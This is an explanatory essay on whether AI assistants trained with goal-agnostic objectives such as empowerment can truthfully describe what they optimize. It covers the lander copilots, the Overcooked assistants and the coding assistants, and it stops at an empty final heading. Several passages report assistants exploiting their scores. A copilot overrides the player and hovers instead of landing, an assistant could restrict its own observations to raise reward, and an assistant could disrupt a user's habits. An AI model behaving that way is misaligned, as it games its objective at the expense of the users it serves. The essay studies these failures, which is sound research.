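# Can an assistant be honest about what it is optimizing if it has no explicit goal?

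## What an assistant optimizes, and what it means to have no explicit goal

An AI assistant is a system that helps a person with a task. It may suggest the next lines of a program, steady a drone or answer questions in a chat window. Engineers usually choose a numerical score, called the training objective, and let an algorithm adjust the system to improve that score, rather than writing out the assistant's behaviour by hand. Sometimes the score measures what the user wants done. Often it measures something else, or something no one could put into a sentence, and then it is hard to say what the assistant could truthfully tell a user who asked about its aim.

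The video game Lunar Lander illustrates the difficulty. The player uses one main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags, and most people crash a lot. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) gave the player a copilot, a neural network that receives the player's key presses and the lander's position, speed and tilt, then controls which engines fire. The flags move every round. The player can see them, but the copilot does not receive their position. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained a similar copilot and added a small bonus to its score for states from which the lander could still end up in many different places. The bonus is a rough measure of the player's control over the craft, known technically as empowerment.

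Suppose the player asks this copilot during the descent, "What are you trying to do?" "Land between the flags" matches the largest item in the score, but the copilot has no reading of where the flags are. "Land where you want to land" sounds better, but nobody gave the network a place to store a guess about where that is. "Keep us steady" describes what a passenger would probably notice. "Raise the expected total of a reward with several terms" describes the training accurately but is of little use to a player in the middle of a landing. The copilot also outputs only engine commands, so somebody would have to build a part that answers in words and decide what information those answers should be based on.

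### Policies, rewards and representations

The vocabulary for such systems comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. At each moment, the thermostat reads the state, which is the room's temperature, and takes an action, turning the heater on or off. The rule that picks the action is the policy; in general, a policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. The thermostat then receives a reward, which the engineer has defined as 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The first policy is random, so the temperature swings about. The algorithm then makes actions more likely in states where they were followed by more reward, and after many rounds the thermostat settles on something like "on below 70, otherwise off". The algorithm increases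 the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

After training, the thermostat on the wall contains a rule about 70 degrees. The reward condition about two degrees exists only in the engineer's training code, and deleting that code would not change how the heater behaves.

The lander copilot computes more about its score while it flies. For each of six possible engine settings, its network estimates the total reward that would follow. The copilot discards the settings whose estimates fall too far below the best one, then picks the remaining setting closest to what the player pressed. But each estimate is a single number that already combines the flags, the tilt and the risk of a crash.

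A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. A learned representation is a vector, or list, of these numbers that the trained network assigns to a situation. Training shapes these vectors to be useful for the output, but they need not correspond to words that people use. The copilot's vectors may well contain information about where the player is heading, since that would help it earn reward. If so, the information could be spread over dozens of numbers, none of which means "landing site".

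### How a language model becomes an assistant

Language models start with a different objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, engineers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert notes that, given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text.

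Engineers fine-tune the model to answer questions, which means they train it further on a smaller, more selective set of material. The first round usually keeps the prediction objective but changes the data to examples of a person asking and an assistant answering. Fine-tuning can alter all of the model's weights. Training an adapter takes less computation. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Removing it restores the original model, so a researcher has two versions that differ only in a known addition.

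Prediction alone does not make an answer tactful or useful, and nobody can write a formula for tact. Engineers therefore have raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a second network stands in for them. This reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r. It treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), and its training raises that probability for the choices the raters made. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

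The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, a whole answer counts as one action, and the reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this stage. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 written examples, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Newer recipes are more complicated. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own data and rewards, and have one final model learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nemotron 3 Ultra. Engineers wrote down every stage of this training, but no single score shaped the final model.

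### The usual way to help: infer the goal, then pursue it

Most research on assistance tries to give the assistant the user's goal. The oldest tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that someone's behaviour would maximize. That alone is not quite enough for an assistant, because, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that watches a person in the morning can infer a desire for coffee but should not start wanting coffee itself. They proposed a two-player game in which the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. They proved that, with the best pair of policies, the robot can choose its actions using only the current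 state and these probabilities.

Researchers now call this an assistance game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large one in an imitation of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 houses. Each block placed or removed correctly earns a point, and each mistake loses one. The assistant's network predicts both these rewards and the person's next actions. When the assistant builds a wall too high and the person removes a block from it, the assistant treats the removal as evidence about the plan and lowers the rest of the wall.

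An assistant of this type could answer the player's question by giving its current estimate of the goal and how sure it is. For example, it could say that the goal is probably a house with walls three blocks high, and that it doesn't yet know about the roof. The estimate may be wrong, but the assistant does act on it.

Reddy and colleagues built versions of the lander copilot with and without an explicit prediction of the player's goal. One version uses a model of how players behave to calculate the most probable landing site. In another, a separate network predicts the site from the player's past actions. Both give the copilot the predicted site as an input, which an engineer could read. The version they used for most of their experiments drops the prediction and gives the copilot the raw key presses instead. The three may feel much alike to the player, but only the first two contain an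 explicit estimate of where the player is going.

Inferring a person's goal requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how people pursue them, and either may be wrong. Some researchers have therefore turned to goal-agnostic assistance, in which the assistant helps a person without being told what the person wants or trying to infer it. This approach usually relies on an intrinsic objective, a score computed during training from the interaction itself rather than from a task that someone specified.

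### Four things that "no explicit goal" can mean

The phrase covers at least four situations, and each puts honesty under strain at a different point.

A fully specified objective can still contain nothing about what the user wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant on such an objective in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They took programs that people had written, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model judge how predictable the continuation was. They kept the longest stretch of code whose probability stayed above a fixed threshold and fine-tuned the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. Their reasoning was that predictable code is drudgery, so the assistant should write it and hand control back to the user at the next real decision. The rule has no term for the program's purpose, whereas the reward in an assistance game has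 a variable that stands for the user's goal, even though it doesn't name that goal. An engineer could describe the rule to the user accurately, but that may not answer the user's question. A user who asks a coding assistant what it is trying to do probably wants to know if it is working towards their program, and an accurate description of the rule might leave them thinking that it is.

A different problem arises when trained networks compute the score. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant's reward is (φ − φ′) · ψ, where all three symbols are learned representations. The vector ψ encodes a future state, φ encodes the present state together with the human's and the assistant's actions, and φ′ leaves out the human's action. The designers intend the reward to be large, roughly, when knowing the human's action changes the forecast of what will happen,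 but nobody can say what earns a high reward in a particular kitchen or on a particular screen without running the networks. The same is true of a reward model trained on human ratings, though the intention behind it is vaguer. It is then unclear how closely a description must fit the actual score to count as honest. An assistant that says "I try to increase your influence over what happens next" is repeating the designers' hope, and it would say the same thing if the networks had learned something a little different.

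A system's training objective can be easy to understand and yet may not exist anywhere inside the system. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 when its final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Training doesn't write that objective into the model; it only makes answers that score well more likely. The model might end up steering towards correct answers, or towards whatever the checking program accepts, or it might just have many habits that tend to score well. Whatever it steers towards, if anything, is its learned goal, which can differ from its training objective. So we have to ask whether the model has a learned goal before we can ask whether its report of one is honest. A model that recites its training objective could be right about how it was trained but wrong about itself. It could also be repeating a sentence from a document about how such models work.

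The last case is a system that has only learned to predict or imitate, such as a base model. Laidlaw and colleagues complain that autocomplete-style coding tools are close to this, since they predict the user's actions when they should complement them. Lambert shows a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia, like the text of a badly scraped web page. If given the lander player's question, a model like that will continue with the sort of text that follows such a question, which could be a helpful robot's reply or a villain's speech. The reply would be a prediction of what somebody might say, and because it is unclear that anyone is speaking, one cannot yet ask whether it is true to the speaker.

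Real assistants tend to fit several of these descriptions at once. The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues combines a rule that omits the user's purpose, a language model that acts as judge, and a training step that imitates human programmers. A commercial chat assistant began as a predictor, was then trained with a reward model, and has whatever goals it learned along the way. The lander copilot is also mixed. Its score includes the flags, so only the bonus for control leaves out what the player wants. But it earned that score over hundreds of practice rounds, and what guides the finished network when the player asks is a separate question.

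## Assistants trained to increase the user's control instead of inferring a goal

The bonus for control in the lander copilot's score comes from an idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a score that would suit any robot or simulated animal in any surroundings, so that engineers would not have to design a new one for each task. They noticed that people seek money, chimpanzees seek rank and good Othello players seek positions with many legal moves, all of which let them do more things later. They called this ability empowerment, and their advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". An assistant can apply the same measure to its user's options.

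### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment builds on mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one variable by seeing another. Take a switch that someone sets by tossing a coin. An observer who hasn't looked at it is uncertain by one bit, the uncertainty in one fair yes-or-no question. The general formula for this uncertainty, or entropy, is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value of X. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X when the observer sees a second variable Y:

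I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a lamp always follows its switch, you can tell the switch's position from the lamp, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp is broken, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp matches the switch nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

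Now let X be a person's action and Y the state of the world some time later. Mutual information then measures how closely the two go together, but it depends on the person's habits as well as on the wiring. Someone who always leaves the switch up has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is zero too, even though the lamp works. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest value that any way of choosing actions could produce:

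E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

In this formula, s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state the agent perceives n steps later, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to their results. For the working lamp, it is 1 bit, whatever the owner does with the switch. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the calculation concerns only what an agent could do. The agent doesn't have to behave in the way that attains the maximum.

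When each action always has the same result, the capacity is log₂ of the number of distinct results. An agent with four moves on an open grid, each ending in a different cell, has a capacity of 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues also let their agent stand still, and in five steps it could reach 61 cells, a capacity of 5.93 bits. An immovable box slightly lowered the capacity of an agent standing nearby, because it blocked some routes. A box that the agent could push raised the capacity to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same final cell with the box in two different places counts as two results. But when the agent's sensor did not register the box, pushing it added nothing. The capacity therefore depends on what the engineer counts as a different result and how many steps ahead the engineer chooses to look.

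### Opening doors

Du and colleagues illustrate the step from an agent's own options to another person's with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot does not know which door they want.

Suppose all the doors start closed. The person can only stay put, so there is one possible result and the person's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the robot opens B, the person can stay or go through, so empowerment rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it opens both B and C, there are three possible results, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A adds nothing because the door is too small for the person to use. Opening D adds nothing once C is open because both lead to the same place.

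A robot that tries to infer the goal might settle on B and help with the wrong door. The robot that maximizes empowerment opens B and C, and the person walks through C. It doesn't have to guess the goal, but it does have to know other things, such as the person's size and where each door leads. Opening B also counts exactly as much as opening C, even if B leads to a broom cupboard. Because of the logarithm, each new destination adds less than the one before. The third adds 0.58 bits, and the hundred-and-first adds only about 0.014.

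### Adding control to a reward

Du and colleagues turn this into a training objective by adding a term to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The first part is meant to cover requirements that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by c. The method is called AvE, for assistance via empowerment.

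They first tried it on a small grid, where they could count results directly. A simulated person heads for a goal square, but blocks stand in the way, and only the assistant can move them. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. It simulates 1,000 paths, counts the different arrangements of the person and the blocks at the end of those paths, and takes the logarithm of that count. A second assistant, used for comparison, keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the person's moves.

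With the person boxed in at the centre and two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials and took 2.57 steps on average. Empowerment also succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from the short list, and 50% of the time when every square was a candidate. In the failed trials, the assistant moved a block onto the goal itself and the person stopped beside it. A person standing still provided no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial timed out. The differences were smaller when the person was boxed into a corner, where goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time even with a poor list. Goal inference is therefore faster when the list is short and includes the true goal, but empowerment is safer when nobody can write a good list.

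Counting end states doesn't work for the lander, because its position varies continuously, and the known ways of computing capacity are too slow to run while somebody plays. Du and colleagues therefore replaced empowerment with a proxy. From each state, they simulate ten random continuations and compute the variance of the lander's final positions.

Variance and capacity can rank the same situations differently. Ten equally likely end points at the whole numbers from 1 to 10 on a line have a variance of 8.25, while two at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25. But a pilot who could choose freely among the ten would have 3.32 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a pilot choosing between the two. Gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving the pilot more control, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere. On the grid, the proxy succeeded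 in 99% to 100% of trials, though more slowly than the direct count. It may be a sensible substitute, but a plain-language description of the copilot would have to account for the difference between variance and capacity.

### The lander study

In the main test, twenty people played Lunar Lander. After 25 practice rounds, each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers did not tell them how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its last key press, and they kept learning during the session. Teams landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus-trained copilot and 17% with the other, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

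The survey results were weaker. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. They rated how much the copilot made parts of the task easier at 6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without it. The p-values, which give the probability of differences at least this large if the copilots were really alike, were 0.025 for control and 0.001 for ease. But the survey asked seven such questions, which made it more likely that at least one p-value would be low by chance. Multiplying each value by seven, a standard correction, gives 0.175 for control and 0.007 for ease, so only ease stays below the customary limit of 0.05. The participants landed more often and found the game easier with the bonus, but the study did not establish that they felt more in control. Their comments suggest this was because the copilot steadied the craft but took away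 some of their command of the side thrusters.

Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the unseen site, so neither was trained on control alone. Each stored the player's last 20 actions, and Du and colleagues expected the landing reward to push a copilot to infer the site from those actions, although they thought this would be very hard to learn. Their experiment shows the effect of adding a small bonus for control to a reward for the task.

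Du and colleagues kept the bonus small because, of the weights they tried with simulated pilots, from 0.00001 to 10, 0.001 gave the best results. Larger weights made the copilot concentrate on stability, and when the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the lander never came down. Hovering earns a larger bonus than landing because a craft in the air can still end up in many places, even though the purpose of the game is to land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the similar example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, though nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children.

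### Counting only the influence a person uses

That work replaces empowerment with effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information computed for the actions a person actually takes. The owner who never touches the switch has an empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0. One reason for the change is that an assistant has records only of what people did, not of the best they could have done. The other is that the assistant should make room for things its user tends to do, but needn't protect every conceivable option.

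The full objective adds up influence over time:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the assistant, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a future state drawn at random, with nearer states more likely. The number γ gives later moments less weight, as it did for the thermostat. Because the formula sums over time, an assistant can act now to give the person's actions more influence later. When the researchers set γ to zero in the assistant's learning, so that it ignored later effects, performance fell sharply.

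Nobody can list the possible futures of a busy kitchen, so the method, called ESR (empowerment via successor representations), estimates the mutual information with the three learned representations in its reward: φ for the present state and both players' actions, φ′ for the same without the human's action, and ψ for a future state. They acquire their meaning through a matching exercise. The algorithm takes N moments from recorded play and pairs each with a state that really did follow. The networks turn moment i into a vector xᵢ and its later state into a vector yᵢ, and the inner product xᵢ · yⱼ serves as a score for how well moment i matches future j. Training then increases

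Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · yᵢ) ) ]

The first term is high when moment i matches its own future better than it matches the other futures in the batch, and the second is high when future i matches its own moment better than it matches the other moments. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. The algorithm applies it twice, once with φ as x and once with φ′ as x.

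If the training goes perfectly, φ · ψ equals the logarithm of P(future | state, both actions) / P(future), plus a constant. For φ′ · ψ the formula is the same except that the human's action is missing. Subtract the second from the first and P(future) cancels, which leaves

(φ − φ′) · ψ = log [ P(future | state, both actions) / P(future | state, assistant's action) ] + constant

The average of this logarithm is the mutual information that the method is meant to increase. Suppose a pot of soup is soon full in 60% of the cases where the cook drops in an onion, but in only 20% of cases overall. If the cook drops in an onion and the pot fills, the reward is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1 using the natural logarithm, apart from the constant.

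The complete algorithm repeats three steps. First, the human and the assistant play a round, which the computer stores. Next, the networks train on the stored rounds. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's policy to earn more of the reward that the networks now compute. Because the reward keeps changing while the assistant learns from it, the finished policy is shaped by a long series of slightly different rewards, not just the last one.

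Because effective empowerment uses people's real actions, it counts what those actions reveal as well as what they cause. Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric and does not distinguish causes from effects, whereas capacity assumes that someone can set the actions freely. A cook who drops in an onion will probably go on to fetch a plate. Adding the onion therefore predicts a served dish partly because it causes one and partly because it reveals the cook's plan, and effective empowerment counts both. The formula has no term for the cook's goal, but training networks to estimate effective empowerment encourages them to pick up clues about that goal.

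### Results in the kitchen, and a theorem

The researchers tested ESR in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. A network trained to imitate recorded human play took the human's part. They compared ESR with three other assistants: AvE, one that infers a reward from behaviour, and one that acts at random. The figures are average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
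|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. The random assistant is the most important comparison, because it outscored AvE in every kitchen and reward inference by a wide margin in one. ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, a real improvement but much smaller than its margin over AvE. In one episode, one pot was nearly full, but the simulated cook was working on an empty one. The assistant waited for the cook to add an onion to the empty pot, then added one itself. An assistant whose goal was to make soup might well have finished the nearly full pot instead.

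None of these tests involved real people, which the researchers list as a limitation. The method also assumes the assistant can observe the human's actions, which is easy in a game but may be hard elsewhere.

They do prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. Suppose that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward the person can expect after that action. The number β measures how consistently the person picks better actions, and at β = 0 the choice would be random. Let J be the person's expected reward, averaged over the reward functions the person might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is

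√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. Turned around, it gives a floor: J is at least (e/β)√E. With β = 5 and an effective empowerment of 0.25, the average reward must be at least 0.27.

The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states. It also assumes that every state remains reachable and that the horizon is long enough (γ close to 1). The uniform spread is a strong assumption because it gives a wish for burnt soup the same weight as a wish for good soup, and the average result can be decent while a particular user does badly. Raising a lower bound also need not raise the quantity it bounds. The theorem makes effective empowerment a more reasonable objective for an assistant that knows nothing about its user, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant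 will help any particular user get what they want.

### Finishing what is predictable

Ellis and colleagues carried effective empowerment over to language models, with the program written so far as the state and pieces of code as the actions. To set the point where their assistant stops writing predictable code, they take the largest number of tokens i for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

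so the stretch as a whole must have a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose that the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The running product is 0.98, then 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45. With η = 0.32 the cut-off is a probability of 0.80, and the assistant learns to write three tokens and hand over. With η = 4 the cut-off is 0.0625, and the assistant would carry on past the fourth.

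An inequality connects this rule to effective empowerment. The influence of the person's next token on the future text is H(next token) − H(next token | future text), and since the second term cannot be negative, the influence is at most H(next token). A predictable token has low entropy, so the person gains little influence by typing it and the assistant may as well type it instead. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from the single continuation in their data, which they admit is rough. Low entropy guarantees low influence, but a token can also be hard to predict without being important. A whimsical variable name may be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, and the assistant would stop for both.

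The method is meant for text that people wrote, but in the experiments a language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the training programs, which were 4,138 attempts at competition problems. The model that judged predictability received the code but not the problem the code was meant to solve.

In the first test Gemma also played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, added up to ten tokens of its own and continued for up to 50 rounds on each of 554 problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher (almost three times as high) with the new assistant than with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same programs. The researchers also accounted for the user's effort by multiplying each correct solution by 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 would score 0.87. The new assistant came first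 on this measure too. The setup somewhat favours the new assistant, because it learned what a user finds predictable from programs that Gemma had written. It still led on both measures when Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer.

Eighteen people then compared the trained assistant with the same language model without the extra training, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and with each assistant for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more in practice (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. A smaller majority, 61%, found its suggestions more relevant, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

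The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and the other made about 333, which were nearly twice as long. By these averages, participants accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant, which they mostly preferred, and 21 from the other. They seem to have liked being interrupted less. That fits the idea of handing control back, but they may also have liked any assistant that kept its suggestions short. In simulated tests, assistants trained to stop after 10 or 20 tokens did worse, but the human study had no such comparison.

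### Influence over things nobody wants

All these methods leave the person's goal out of the score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that, as a result, an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer a situation in which the person cannot attain any goal.

Their example gives a person four possible goals and three time steps, and gives a robot two options. The first is to block access to every goal and let the person play with seven switches that have no bearing on any of them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 choices, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second is to freeze the switches and clear the way to the goals. The person can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none,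 which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher with the useless switches, and adding more switches or time steps widens the gap without limit.

Effective empowerment does better here, as long as the person only ever tries to reach one of the four goals. The score is then 0 bits when the way is blocked, because the person changes nothing, and 2 bits when it is clear. But if the person gave up and started flipping switches, the board would add to the score again.

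The effective version has its own weakness because mutual information measures whether different wishes lead to different results, but not whether they are the right results. In another of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person with two possible goals uses an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time, and the mutual information between the goal and what happens is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each attempt leads to the other goal, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, even though the person never succeeds. A real user would presumably notice the swap and reverse the controls, but some wrong results are harder to undo.

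One solution is to put goals back into the score without guessing which one the person has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the robot a long list of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they held each one. For every goal g, the robot calculates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where ζ is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Someone who can surely attain any of k goals has log₂ k bits, as with the doors. At ζ = 2, a goal with a 50% chance adds a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one. This measure would solve the problem of the rewired interface, where every C(g) is zero. Whether it would solve the switchboard problem depends on whether the engineer includes switch positions in the list of goals.

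Heitzig and Potham also combine many people's power into one measure, with extra weight for people who have little. This is meant to guard against helping one user at another's expense, the problem studied in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). Their robot has no estimate of anyone's actual goal. So far the proposal is a theory with worked examples, and they leave large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper.

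For chat assistants, training for empowerment is still mostly a recommendation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a reward model on 360 prompts written to draw out replies that could disempower the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced several replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. It sometimes picked a potentially disempowering reply when other replies without that potential were available, possibly because people themselves prefer such replies in the short term. The researchers recommend developing reward models that explicitly include empowerment as a training signal.

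## What a true description of such an assistant would say

An engineer who adds a voice to the lander copilot, the kitchen assistant or the coding assistant has to decide how it answers "What are you trying to do?" It could put its training formula into words, offer a friendlier summary such as "I keep your options open", or give the answer most users would hope for, "I am helping you reach your goal". Each is partly right, but the answers that are easier to understand are harder to defend.

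### The formula in words

The copilot might say, "In training I earned points for landing between the flags, plus a small bonus when ten random continuations of the flight ended far apart." The kitchen assistant might say, "In training I earned points when a forecast of what would happen next changed after your action was taken into account." The coding assistant might say, "I learned to keep writing code as long as another language model could predict it, and then to stop."

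These sentences are true because they describe what the engineers did, and their truth depends on the words "in training" and "learned". Without them, "I maximize the spread of ten random continuations" would be a claim about what the finished copilot computes in flight. The coding assistant never applies its threshold, because Ellis and colleagues used it only to choose the training examples.

"I maximize your empowerment" is less accurate, because the code computes a variance proxy that agrees with empowerment only under certain assumptions. In the lander study, Du and colleagues call this proxy "empowerment". They compared it with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both were highest with the pendulum upright, so the proxy is not arbitrary. But it assumes that noise is small compared with the effects of actions. It is also unclear whose control it measures. The player and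 the copilot steer the same craft, and the ten continuations are random, so the bonus for a given state would be just as large if the copilot ignored the player.

The coding assistant's threshold is further from the definition. Ellis and colleagues say it gives an approximate upper bound on empowerment "under certain assumptions". In their introduction, they say the assistant estimates whether its actions help a person solve more tasks more quickly. But the algorithm measures how likely a stretch of text is, not tasks or speed, and it assumes that users would accept any suggestion that matches what the original programmer wrote next.

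The kitchen assistant's reward comes closest, though even that estimate includes an unknown constant. This doesn't change which behaviour scores best, but it means the user may still have some influence when the reward is zero.

These differences affect what the assistants do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compared its method, ESR, with that of Du and colleagues on the grid where an assistant moves blocks out of a person's way. Both methods would naturally be summarized as "I maximize your empowerment," but their results differed as the task got harder. With two blocks, they ended up with similar rewards. On the harder versions, with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant moving at random.

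Even an exact description of the formula leaves out what the user can expect. For example, a player who hears about the bonus would find it hard to work out that a larger bonus would have kept the lander hovering.

### "I keep your options open"

This answer fits the robot that opens doors better than it fits the copilot, because most of the copilot's reward came from landing, which ends the flight's options. Players also did not always find their options open. When Du and colleagues asked them whether the copilot often overrode useful controls, the average response on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant strong agreement, was 4.5 with the bonus and 5.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A player who had just lost the use of a side thruster might reasonably dispute the copilot's description of itself.

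The coding assistant would be more accurate if it said, "I leave the unpredictable choices to you." Users can still reject the predictable code it writes, so they lose no options, but those who want an unusual solution have to read and reject the usual one first.

The kitchen assistant needs a closer look, because its score depends on what the user actually does. The inequality behind the coding assistant's threshold applies here too. If A is the user's action in state s and S⁺ is a later state, then

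I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

The user's measured influence in a state therefore cannot exceed the entropy of their choice of action there. It is 0 bits for a user who always does the same thing in that state, at most 0.47 bits for one who splits 90/10 between two actions, and at most 1 bit for one who splits 50/50.

If a person goes to the medicine cabinet every morning without fail, their effective empowerment at that moment is zero whether the cabinet opens or the assistant has locked it. Locking it might lower the score later, if missing the medicine limits what the person can do that afternoon, but it doesn't lower the morning's term. The score favours states in which the user's choices vary. If a cook always uses the nearer pot in one kitchen and alternates between two pots in another, the second kitchen can earn a higher score even if the cook prefers the first. An assistant could also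 raise the score by disrupting a habit so that the cook has to choose each time.

If an assistant trains with many users who want different things, the differences between them also raise the entropy. "Your options" would then mean something like "the range of things that people do in your position".

Rare choices count for little. Another way to write the same quantity is

I(A; S⁺ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × D(a)

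where the sum runs over the user's possible actions, π(a | s) is the probability that the user picks action a, and D(a) measures how far the futures that follow a differ from the user's average future. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities.) Suppose that two actions always lead to different results and the user splits 90/10. D is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for the usual action and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, for the rare one. The weighted average is 0.47 bits.

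At one point, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates the mutual information with the largest D instead of the average. That would give 3.32 bits here, more than the 1 bit possible for a choice between two actions. The equation holds only if the user picks actions with the probabilities that attain the channel's capacity, which in this example are 50/50 and make both values of D 1 bit. The error doesn't harm the algorithm, which trains on averages, but it could mislead someone writing a description for users. A score based on the maximum would protect a person's most distinctive option however rarely they used it, whereas an exit that someone takes 1% of the time adds at most 0.08 bits to the average.

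The relevant futures are also limited to those the assistant can observe. According to the same work, an assistant that can restrict its own observations might earn a higher reward without helping anyone. A more accurate answer from the kitchen assistant would be "I learned to favour situations where the choices you tend to make have different results that I can see."

People may not want their options kept open, even when that accurately describes what an assistant does. The family in the earlier example closed off options on purpose by having a child. If an assistant discouraged them and explained that it was keeping their options open, it would be telling the truth but working against them. An assistant optimizing effective empowerment might or might not discourage them, depending on how much their choices varied before and after the birth, so they couldn't predict from the slogan what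 it would do.

### "I am helping you reach your goal"

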